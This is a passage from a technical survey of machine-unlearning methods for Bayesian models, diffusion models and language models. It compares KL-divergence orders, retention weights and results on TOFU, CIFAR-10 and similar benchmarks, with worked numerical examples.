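Nguyen, Oikawa and colleagues argue that two features of MCU protect it from over-erasure. The stored samples keep the result in a region where the full-data posterior is high, and g(θ) differs from the log-density of the retrained posterior only by a constant. By contrast, simply making the erased data as improbable as possible ruins the fit to the remaining data within 100 steps in their linear regression example.

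Restricting the samples to a region protects against over-erasure in the same way as limiting the number of draws in rKL, and it causes the same under-erasure. Flattening, by design, also weakens this protection. The exact ranking is the stronger part of the argument because it removes the mismatch that causes over-erasure and still holds when the samples spread out.

In the diabetes experiment, Nguyen, Oikawa and colleagues trained a logistic regression with nine parameters on 590 patients. They then erased 200 patients at a time, using 23 different selections that each changed the model. They stored 10,000 samples and compared MCU with Bayesian inference forgetting (BIF), which shifts the samples and uses the remaining data. On the training and erased data, MCU's accuracy was closer to that of retraining than BIF's was, especially with a = 0.1. On the test set, MCU stayed close to retraining,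 while BIF's accuracy dropped significantly. MCU was also much faster than BIF or retraining.

For phishing detection, the training set had 100,000 web pages. In each of 20 runs, the labels of 200 similar pages were flipped, and those pages were then erased. With five features and a = 0.01, MCU and BIF raised the corrupted model's accuracy by about the same amount. With all 52 features, MCU still improved the model, but BIF improved it more.

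This reversal may occur because flattening requires so many draws. With 52 weights and a bias, getting one effective sample at a = 0.01 would take about 10⁴⁵ draws, so a single stored sample probably has nearly all of the samples' total weight. Nguyen, Oikawa and colleagues say they chose problems of moderate dimension because MCMC works poorly in high dimensions. Storage is another obstacle, since 10,000 samples of a network with a million weights would take ten billion numbers.

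Operators can also use MCU to find harmful data. In four of the corrupted phishing sets, erasing the 200 mislabelled pages raised accuracy, while erasing random groups of 200 correctly labelled pages usually lowered it. They can test many groups this way without retraining for each.

### Shifting every sample

Fu, He and Tao (2022), in *Knowledge Removal in Sampling-Based Bayesian Inference*, keep the samples but move them all by the same amount. They look for the shift that minimises the KL divergence from the shifted posterior to the retrained one, and approximate it with an influence function, a first-order estimate of how the erased data affected the result:

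shift = H⁻¹ · (−Σ E[∇ log p(z|θ)])

The sum runs over the erased examples z, and H is the average curvature of the negative log posterior for the full data. This method does not divide by a small likelihood, which is the step that makes the EUBO diverge.

They prove that, for m erased examples out of N,

KL[shifted ‖ retrained posterior] = KL for the best possible shift + O(m⁴/N³)

The theorem assumes exact posterior samples and a loss that is smooth and strongly convex near the solution. It guarantees that the method comes close to the best shift, but the best shift may be far from the result of retraining. Erasing data should normally widen the posterior, but a shift can't change its shape, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge.

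A Gaussian example, again this reference's own, shows the size of both errors. Suppose the erased data supply a fraction f of the posterior's precision in every direction. Because H still includes the erased data, the samples move only a fraction 1 − f of the way to the retrained mean, so the method errs towards under-erasure. Even the best shift leaves a divergence of about f²/4 per parameter, because shifting the samples doesn't change their width. With f = 0.1, the samples cover 90% of the distance, and the unchanged width adds a divergence of about 0.0027 per parameter, or 1.7 for 650 parameters.

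The published results fit this pattern. Fu and colleagues trained a small Bayesian convolutional network on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, then erased either 3,000 or all 5,000 of the images in one class. The table shows the classification error on the erased images and the success of a membership inference attack, which is an attempt to determine whether an image was in the training data.

| Model | Error, 3,000 erased | Error, 5,000 erased | Attack, 3,000 erased | Attack, 5,000 erased |
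|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.9% | 19.1% | 80% | 81% |
| Shifted samples | 31.1% | 74.0% | 69% | 27% |
| Retrained | 46.7% | 100% | 52% | 0% |

The shift covers 44% of the gap in error for 3,000 images and 68% for the whole class. Test error stays close to that of the retrained model, so there is no sign of catastrophic unlearning. However, the estimated KL divergence from the retrained posterior falls by only 0.2% and 0.5%, respectively. The shift may leave the distribution almost as far from the retrained posterior as before, or the estimate may mostly reflect differences in shape.

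The method only needs to store the samples, but computing H uses the full data. Fu and colleagues give a faster way to calculate the correction, and in their tests this calculation took much less time than retraining.

### What happens after many requests?

Exact deletion gives the same result whether the operator handles deletion requests one by one or together, as the coherence condition of Montcho and colleagues requires. In the Gibbs algorithms of Bermudez and colleagues, exact deletion keeps the number of examples times the regularisation factor constant, so each result is a valid starting point for the next request. Subtracting stored factors also gives the same result in any order, provided the factors aren't updated between requests.

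Variational unlearning refits the distribution after each request, which breaks the equivalence. Nguyen, Low and Jaillet proposed pooling all the erased data and unlearning them from the original q(θ|D), which avoids the repeated refits. But the operator must then keep the data that people asked to have deleted, along with a posterior that still reflects those data.

The two-parameter example shows that pooling can even increase the error. The retrained mean of each parameter is 0, and the erased data measure θ₁ + θ₂ with total precision k. The table shows the EUBO's result when the same data are erased in one request, two equal requests or very many tiny ones. These figures are this reference's own and assume that every fit converges.

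| k | One pooled request | Two requests | Very many requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 0.9 | −9 | −1.2 | −0.45 |
| 1.5 | no minimum | −4.5 | −0.75 |

Division creates a false correlation between the parameters, and each mean-field refit discards it before the next request. A pooled request has no refits in between, so the full correlation affects the result. Erasing one at a time helps less in the logistic example. After eight labels, it gives a mean near 0, compared with −1.8 for pooling and 1.0 for retraining, but after all ten, both procedures give a mean of about −4. Neither procedure is always safer, so an operator who has some remaining data should check both.

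Language models can face the same problem. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) warns that errors too small to matter in one round could build up over several. On the forgotten text, its method stayed close to retraining over five rounds of 80 examples each.

With access to the remaining data, each update can correct errors left by earlier ones. Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* for a class of convex models that includes ridge and logistic regression, each fitted as a single setting of the parameters. After each deletion, their method takes Newton steps, which use the gradient and curvature of the loss on the remaining data to move towards the solution that retraining would give. It then adds random noise to the published model to hide any leftover error.

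If the operator may keep an unpublished, noise-free model, one step per deletion is enough to protect each published model on its own, and two are enough to protect the whole published sequence. If the operator may keep only the noisy published models, two steps are enough for the first guarantee and three for the second. These results hold with high probability even when a fixed fraction of the data set is deleted one example at a time.

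Shang and colleagues ran a simulation with 1,200 examples and 300 deletions, using the stricter rule of keeping only published models. When the guarantee covered the whole sequence, the starting model at the last deletion was on average about 3,300 times the permitted distance from the retrained solution. One Newton step reduced this to 139 times, and the final result was well within the limit. The theory does not cover neural networks or people who decide whether to request deletion after seeing the published models.

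Storing information for later requests also saves time only if the later savings exceed the time spent preparing it. *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* (2026) tests a non-Bayesian method that estimates its target distributions once and reuses them. Over eight requests of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images each, the faster version took 461 seconds in total, compared with 9,854 for retraining each time. The standard version was still slower than retraining after all eight requests, because training the extra models for its initial estimate took so long.

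Nguyen, Low and Jaillet suggest that operators who have kept the remaining data unlearn quickly when a request arrives, then continue training on that data to improve the result. This limits how long an error can persist, but it gives up part of the saving in storage and computation.

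## Does the order of the KL divergence matter for image generators and language models?

Image generators and language models rarely come with a posterior over their parameters. Most unlearning methods for them adjust a single set of weights and compare distributions over outputs, which are images for a generator and the next token (a word or part of a word) for a language model. Many of these methods also have a different goal, which is to stop a generator from producing a concept, such as a painter's style, or a chatbot from stating a fact, whether or not retraining would have had that effect.

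The EUBO and rKL share one target, but with distributions over outputs, swapping the arguments can change the target itself.

### The EUBO applied to a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps, using a network trained to predict the noise. Panda, Varun and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning in Diffusion models under Data Constraints*, keep the Bayesian setting for such models. Their method, variational diffusion unlearning (VDU), starts from the division rule and minimises

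KL[candidate ‖ full-data posterior ÷ likelihood of the erased images]

over the network's parameters. This is the EUBO, with independent Gaussians for both the candidate and the full-data posterior. They list moment matching and importance sampling as alternatives, which would lead towards rKL, but chose the EUBO's order because earlier work found it better for complex models.

In practice, VDU adjusts one setting of the weights, θ, and minimises

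−(1−γ) · (noise-prediction error on the erased images) + γ · Σ (θᵢ − μᵢ)² / (2σᵢ²)

where μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of each weight under the old posterior. The first term makes the network worse at predicting noise in the erased images. The second is the retention term without its variance parts. The ratio γ/(1−γ) acts as a retention weight, but the error is an average over images, not a sum, so γ = 0.5 does not give the weight of one that the division rule requires.

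VDU's loss also lacks the EUBO's guarantee. The likelihood of a diffusion model is hard to compute, so training raises a lower bound on it by reducing the noise-prediction error. Raising the bound raises the likelihood's minimum possible value, but lowering the bound, as VDU does, doesn't force the likelihood down (this objection is the reference's own).

Panda and colleagues acknowledge that the first term is unbounded. The network's output layer is typically linear, so the error and the penalty both grow quadratically in that layer's weights. Whether the loss has a minimum then depends on which coefficient is larger, as in the earlier squared-error examples. The table shows the results of erasing the digit 1 from a generator of handwritten digits. The second column gives the reduction in generated 1s, and the third gives the distance between the generated images and the remaining data,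 where lower is better.

| Epochs of unlearning | Reduction in 1s | Distance from remaining data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 14 |
| 2 | 87% | 34 |
| 3 | 98% | 56 |
| 4 | 99.6% | 106 |
| 5 | 100% | 219 |

The operator has to stop in time, as with the EUBO when its target is improper. After one epoch, VDU beats three other methods on this task, the best of which achieves a 57% reduction at a distance of 66. But the competing methods run without their loss on the remaining data in this comparison, because VDU doesn't use that data. Fine-tuning on the remaining data for one epoch does better than all of them, with a 90% reduction at a distance of 6.

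### Dividing or subtracting the unwanted images

*Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Khalafi, Ribeiro and Ding, 2026) works directly with distributions over images. Let O be the original model's distribution, U the distribution of unwanted images and M the distribution of the model after unlearning. The paper formulates unlearning as three problems, each keeping M close to O while a constraint keeps M away from U.

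| Problem | Minimise | Constraint | Solution, up to scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | KL[M ‖ O] | KL[M ‖ U] ≥ b | O^(1+η) / U^η |
| Forward KL | KL[O ‖ M] | KL[U ‖ M] ≥ b | O − a·U |
| Likelihood | KL[M ‖ O] | average of U under M ≤ ε | O · exp(−c·U) |

The names follow textbook usage, so "reverse KL" here means the KL divergence with its arguments in the same order as in the EUBO. The numbers η, a and c are zero or positive and depend on how strict the constraint is.

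The first solution comes from minimising KL[M ‖ O] − m·KL[M ‖ U], where m is the weight that enforces the constraint. Collecting terms gives

(1−m) · E_M[log M] − E_M[log O] + m · E_M[log U]

For m below 1, the minimum is proportional to O^(1/(1−m)) / U^(m/(1−m)), which matches the form in the table with η = m/(1−m). At m = 1 or above, the problem is infeasible or degenerate.

So the EUBO's order leads to division, and reversing it leads to subtraction. In an example constructed for this reference, a generator produces three kinds of image, A, B and C. A tenth of its training images are unwanted, and of these 1% are A, 9% are B and 90% are C. We set η and c so that every method leaves the same share of C as retraining would.

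| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Retrained | 66.6% | 32.3% | 1.1% |
| Forward KL, a = 0.1 | 66.6% | 32.3% | 1.1% |
| Likelihood, c = 2.65 | 70.4% | 28.5% | 1.1% |
| Reverse KL, η = 0.41 | 85.6% | 13.2% | 1.1% |

Subtraction gives exactly the same result as retraining because a generator's output is a mixture of what it learned from different images. In a posterior over parameters, the likelihoods of different examples multiply, so division is exact. Dividing outputs inflates whatever is rare among the unwanted images, here A, because the divisor is small. Division inflates the tails of an approximate posterior for the same reason. The likelihood solution can't cause this inflation because it divides by exp(c·U), which is never less than 1.

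Khalafi, Ribeiro and Ding see the effect in a mixture of three Gaussians. When they unlearn one peak under the reverse-KL constraint, the peaks they want to keep move away from it. If the Gaussians have equal variance and the unwanted peak is at ν, a kept peak at μ moves to about μ + η(μ − ν) (this reference's own calculation). Under the likelihood constraint, the kept peaks stay in place.

The forward-KL problem requires only samples of the unwanted images, so it suits removing particular training images. The other two problems require a diffusion model of the unwanted distribution. To remove a concept, Khalafi and colleagues get this model by prompting the original model with that concept.

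The operator chooses the constraint level b or ε, and the algorithm finds the corresponding weight. It alternates between improving the model for the current weights and adjusting the weights, raising a weight when its constraint is violated and lowering it when there is slack. They prove that this approach has the same optimal value as the constrained problem, even though the KL constraints are not convex, assuming the network can represent any required distribution. In practice, they expect a larger gap between the two values when constraints are aggressive or when wanted and unwanted concepts are closely entangled.

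A constraint level is directly interpretable, and each unwanted image can have its own. In one experiment, researchers removed three memorised faces from a generator of celebrity portraits. Their method put more weight on the faces that were harder to remove, so the model deviated less from the original than it did with equal weights, for the same degree of unlearning. The reverse-KL version showed a similar advantage over equal weights when removing several concepts from Stable Diffusion v1.4, a text-to-image model.

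They tested the likelihood version by removing horses from pictures of cowboys. An earlier concept-erasing method, which uses the division target, also removed the horses, but the likelihood version kept the cowboys closer to the original model's. This comparison supports the example above but doesn't test KL order, since both problems minimise KL[M ‖ O]. The forward- and reverse-KL experiments don't show which order works better either, because they used different models and tasks.

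### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation

Early unlearning methods for language models used gradient ascent, which reverses training on the erased data. They minimise

E[log π_θ(y|x)]

where x is a prompt from the erased data, y is its original answer and π_θ is the model's distribution. For a single setting of the weights, this is the EUBO's forgetting term without the KL term that anchors the candidate. It has no lower bound, because the logarithm falls without limit as the probability of the answer approaches zero.

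The gradient also doesn't fade once the answer is forgotten. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) points out that in a simple linear classifier, each step on an already forgotten example still moves the weights by about the same amount. In the paper's tests on a language model, general performance quickly dropped to zero and the output became gibberish. The model first moved closer to the retrained one and then away from it, just as the EUBO's candidate passes the correct mean in the two-parameter example.

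They proposed negative preference optimisation (NPO) as a replacement. It adapts direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, by keeping only the rejected ones. With r = π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x), the answer's probability relative to the original model, the loss is

(2/β) · E[log(1 + r^β)]

For small β, r^β is about 1 + β log r, so the loss is close to (2/β) log 2 + E[log r]. Apart from constants, this is gradient ascent. For larger β, the gradient on each example equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by

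2r^β / (1 + r^β)

This factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less probable. When the probability falls to a thousandth of its original value, the factor is 0.97 for β = 0.01, 0.67 for β = 0.1 and 0.002 for β = 1. So NPO weakens erasure as the model moves away from its starting point, whereas Nguyen and colleagues' threshold λ switches it off abruptly.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for logistic regression with nearly orthogonal erased inputs, the distance the parameters move grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO. NPO therefore slows the collapse, but it doesn't remove the cause, because its loss approaches its minimum possible value, zero, only as the answer's probability approaches zero. A retrained model would usually give the answer some probability.

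NPO was tested on TOFU, a set of questions about 200 fictitious authors, with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The score was the p-value of a test comparing the unlearned model's results with the retrained model's, so erasing too much lowers the score, just as erasing too little does. Values above 0.05 counted as meaningful forgetting. With 5% of the authors erased, only the NPO methods scored above 0.05. At 10%, only NPO with an added loss on the remaining data did so while largely preserving the model's general performance.

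### A divergence with an upper limit

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, train the model to give a fixed reply, "No idea", to questions about the erased facts. Their method, JensUn, uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) for both forgetting and retention:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL[P ‖ M] + ½ KL[Q ‖ M], with M = ½(P + Q)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is symmetric, so order doesn't matter, and it never exceeds log 2. With KL, only one order would be usable. KL[reply ‖ model] is the usual training loss on the reply, but KL[model ‖ reply] is infinite because the model gives some probability to tokens that are not in the reply.

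KL[reply ‖ model] can't fall below zero, so it has no runaway minimum. Singh and colleagues trace its harm to the first steps of unlearning instead. If the model gives the desired token a probability s, the total size of the gradient with respect to the model's output scores is

2(1 − s) for KL and s(1 − s) · log((1 + s)/s) for JSD

At s = 0.0001, these are 2.0 and 0.0009. The retention term has no gradient at the start because the model still equals the original, so under KL the forgetting term makes large changes unopposed. Under JSD, the two terms grow together.

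The comparison used 100 obscure historical facts and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. A fact counts as remembered if the model correctly answers any of several rephrasings of the question. The win rate compares general responses with the original model's, and 0.5 means equal quality. The last column is for the unlearned model after further training on unrelated facts.

| Method | Erased facts remembered | Remaining facts correct | Win rate | Erased facts after further training |
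|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 60% | 0.50 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0% | 0% | 0 | – |
| Gradient ascent plus loss on remaining data | 2% | 47% | 0.22 | 51% |
| NPO | 6% | 45% | 0.27 | – |
| KL | 1% | 51% | 0.36 | 40% |
| JensUn | 0% | 56% | 0.48 | 3% |

KL and JensUn erased facts almost equally well at first, but 40% of the erased facts returned under KL after training on unrelated facts, so much of the knowledge must have remained in the weights. As in the coin example, checking the answers alone would have been misleading. JensUn was also more resistant to harder tests. After a longer unlearning run, training on the remaining facts brought back 3% of the erased facts under JensUn and 51% under KL.

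The experiment can't isolate the effect of the bound, because it changes the divergence in both terms and the methods also use different learning rates and weights. It also doesn't compare the models with a retrained one, which would never have seen these facts and might guess instead of saying "No idea". Singh and colleagues found refusals or degenerate repetition in 4.2% of answers about remaining facts, rising to 9% for facts close to one erased topic, the Cod Wars.

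### Forgetting by training on the model's own answers

Models that train repeatedly on their own output tend to lose variety, a phenomenon called model collapse. Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, cause it deliberately for selected questions. Their partial model collapse (PMC) works in rounds:

1. Sample n answers to a question from the current model.
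2. Pick one at random, with probability proportional to exp(reward/τ), where τ is a temperature.
3. Train the model on that answer and on examples from the remaining data.

The reward is higher when an answer overlaps less with the model's original answer. Training on the selected answers minimises KL[selected answers ‖ model], which has the same order as rKL. Like rKL, PMC fits a distribution to weighted draws, but the weights come from the reward instead of the inverse likelihood, and the draws come from the current model instead of the old one.

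With many samples per round, t rounds change the original distribution p₀ to approximately p₀ · exp(t · reward/τ) (this reference's own derivation). Nothing in the process makes it stop at the retrained model. Scholten and colleagues prove that in the ideal case, it continues until only answers with the highest reward remain. They also note that the model must give such answers some probability at the start. rKL has a similar limitation because it can't reach parameters outside the range of its draws.

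On TOFU, Scholten and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings for each method, and PMC achieved a better trade-off between forgetting and general performance than gradient ascent, NPO and other baselines. It also leaked less when an attacker sampled 100 answers to each question or forced the reply to begin with "The answer is:". They see an advantage in not training on the true answers, but the reward uses the model's original answer, which will often contain the information to be removed.

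They also found over-erasure in NPO when they turned 84 questions about erased authors into multiple-choice questions. Where NPO had made one option very improbable, that option was often the correct one, so an attacker could find the erased fact by choosing the answer the model rated least likely. PMC showed no such pattern. The over-erased model in the logistic example would leak in the same way as NPO.

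NPO also affected unrelated text. On Wikipedia passages, it lowered the probability of words that occur in the erased data by an average of 0.12 compared with a model trained only on the remaining data. For PMC, the differences were small and centred on zero.

After unlearning with PMC, a model's outputs include invented facts and gibberish as well as refusals. Scholten and colleagues don't claim that the unlearned model resembles a retrained one. They consider that a harder question, which current tests cannot settle.

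### What happens when only the order changes?

*Unilogit* (Vasilev, Herold and colleagues, 2025) compares the two orders directly, but only in the forgetting term. Its target copies the current model's predictions, except that it lowers the probability of the token to be forgotten to 1/V, where V is the vocabulary size. In the paper's experiments, using KL[model ‖ target] led to better forgetting than using KL[target ‖ model].

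Both orders have the same minimum here, so the difference must come from the path towards it. The table, calculated for this reference, gives the size of the gradient on the forgotten token's score for V = 32,000, assuming the target is held fixed during each step.

| Probability of the forgotten token | KL[model ‖ target] | KL[target ‖ model] |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
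| 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

KL[model ‖ target] pushes harder over most of the range, which fits the finding. But it barely pushes on tokens that the model has memorised almost perfectly, so the advantage may not hold for verbatim text. Vasilev and colleagues also cite work in which models trained with the two orders eventually converged to similar distributions.

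The 1/V target itself probably erases too much. A retrained model has still learned the language, so it would give a plausible word far more than a 1 in 32,000 chance. The argument for 1/V is based partly on untrained models, which predict nearly uniformly.

Papers differ on which order to use for the retention term. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) calls KL[original ‖ model] the standard choice because it penalises the model for giving low probability to tokens the original was confident about. *SEPS* (2025) and *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) use the opposite order.

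| Method | Forgetting term | Retention term |
|---|---|---|
| Panda and colleagues | likelihood of erased images | KL[candidate ‖ old posterior], over parameters |
| Khalafi and colleagues, reverse KL | KL[model ‖ unwanted] | KL[model ‖ original] |
| Khalafi and colleagues, forward KL | KL[unwanted ‖ model] | KL[original ‖ model] |
| Khalafi and colleagues, likelihood | average of unwanted density | KL[model ‖ original] |
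| Zhang and colleagues, KL variant | gradient ascent | KL[model ‖ original] |
| Singh and colleagues | JSD to a refusal | JSD to the original |
| Scholten and colleagues | KL[selected answers ‖ model] | KL[remaining data ‖ model] |
| Vasilev and colleagues | KL[model ‖ target] | KL[original ‖ model] |
| *Unlearning What Matters* | token-level loss | KL[original ‖ model] |
| *SEPS* | several losses | KL[model ‖ original] |
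| *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* | likelihood or NPO-type loss | KL[model ‖ original] |

No study appears to have compared the two orders in the retention term with everything else equal. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) compares kinds of retention term alongside NPO and recommends KL over the ordinary training loss, but doesn't examine the order.

For a rough idea of when the order would matter, suppose unlearning changes the probability of one token on the remaining data, and all other tokens keep their relative probabilities.

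| Change in probability | KL[original ‖ model] | KL[model ‖ original] |
|---|---|---|
| Good answer falls from 50% to 40% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Good answer falls from 50% to 0.1% | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Nonsense rises from one in a million to 50% | 0.7 | 6.2 |

The two orders of the KL divergence are almost identical when the model changes only slightly, so a method that keeps the model close to the original on the remaining data should work about equally well with either. When the change is large, KL[original ‖ model] protects better against losing answers the original could give, while KL[model ‖ original] protects better against gibberish.

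The order matters more if the KL term also covers the erased prompts. Suppose gradient ascent lowers an answer's probability from its original value o, and the KL term has weight α. With KL[model ‖ original], the penalty stays finite as the probability approaches zero, so no weight is large enough to stop gradient ascent. KL[original ‖ model] does stop it if α exceeds 1/o, and the answer's probability then settles at (αo − 1)/(α − 1). This result, also this reference's own calculation, is the subtraction formula again.

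rKL's protection, which comes from drawing parameters from the old posterior, doesn't carry over to language models. A language model's KL term sums over the whole vocabulary at each position, and the preceding text comes from the data in either order, so neither order samples from the changing model. For diffusion models, the sampling difference returns. KL[model ‖ original] needs images from the changing model, while KL[original ‖ model] can use stored ones.

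### How much weight should retention get?

Zhang and colleagues varied the weight of the loss on the remaining data from 0 to 5 while erasing 10% of the TOFU authors with NPO. General performance rose as the weight increased. On the erased questions, the model came closer to the retrained model up to a weight of 2, then moved further away. Zhang and colleagues suggest that retention helps the model keep its sentence patterns, so that it gives fluent but wrong answers, as a retrained model would. They needed more weight for larger requests, using 5 to erase half of the authors and 12 to erase 90%.

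JensUn has a wide safe range followed by a sudden loss of forgetting, as the next table shows.

| Retention weight in JensUn | Erased facts remembered | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0.48 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 38% | 0.52 |
| 5 | 48% | 0.52 |

Gradient ascent combined with the loss on the remaining data shows a similar jump. Raising the retention weight from 0.95 to 0.98 increases the share of facts remembered from 16% to 67%. The method's win rate never exceeds 0.31. The model also learns new answers from the retention term. At 0.98, it answers 84% of the remaining questions correctly, up from 53% originally. JensUn's accuracy on these questions stays near the original level because it copies the original model's predictions.

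For VDU, the reduction in generated 1s varies between 55% and 75% as γ rises from 0 to 0.8, with no clear trend. At γ = 1, the loss contains no forgetting term, yet the reduction is still 17% for the digit 1 and 21% for images of butcher shops. Differences of this size may therefore have little to do with forgetting. For PMC, larger retention weights improve general performance but can reduce forgetting.

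The subtraction formula gives one case in which the data determine the right weight, as they do for the weight of one in the EUBO. Suppose the retention loss covers all the original data, and a share w of that data is to be erased. If the model is free to set every probability, gradient ascent with weight w on the average erased example exactly cancels the erased examples' contribution and leaves the retrained distribution. For a request to erase 1% of the data, the correct weight is 0.01. Above w, the loss has no minimum if any erased example is absent from the remaining data, because the model can keep reducing the loss by lowering that example's probability (this argument is the reference's own).

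Most methods for language models compute the retention loss on the remaining data alone. By the same argument, any positive weight on gradient ascent is then too large, which would explain why adding this loss delays the collapse without preventing it. The exact value of w is only a guide for real networks, because they can't set every probability freely and related examples share weights.
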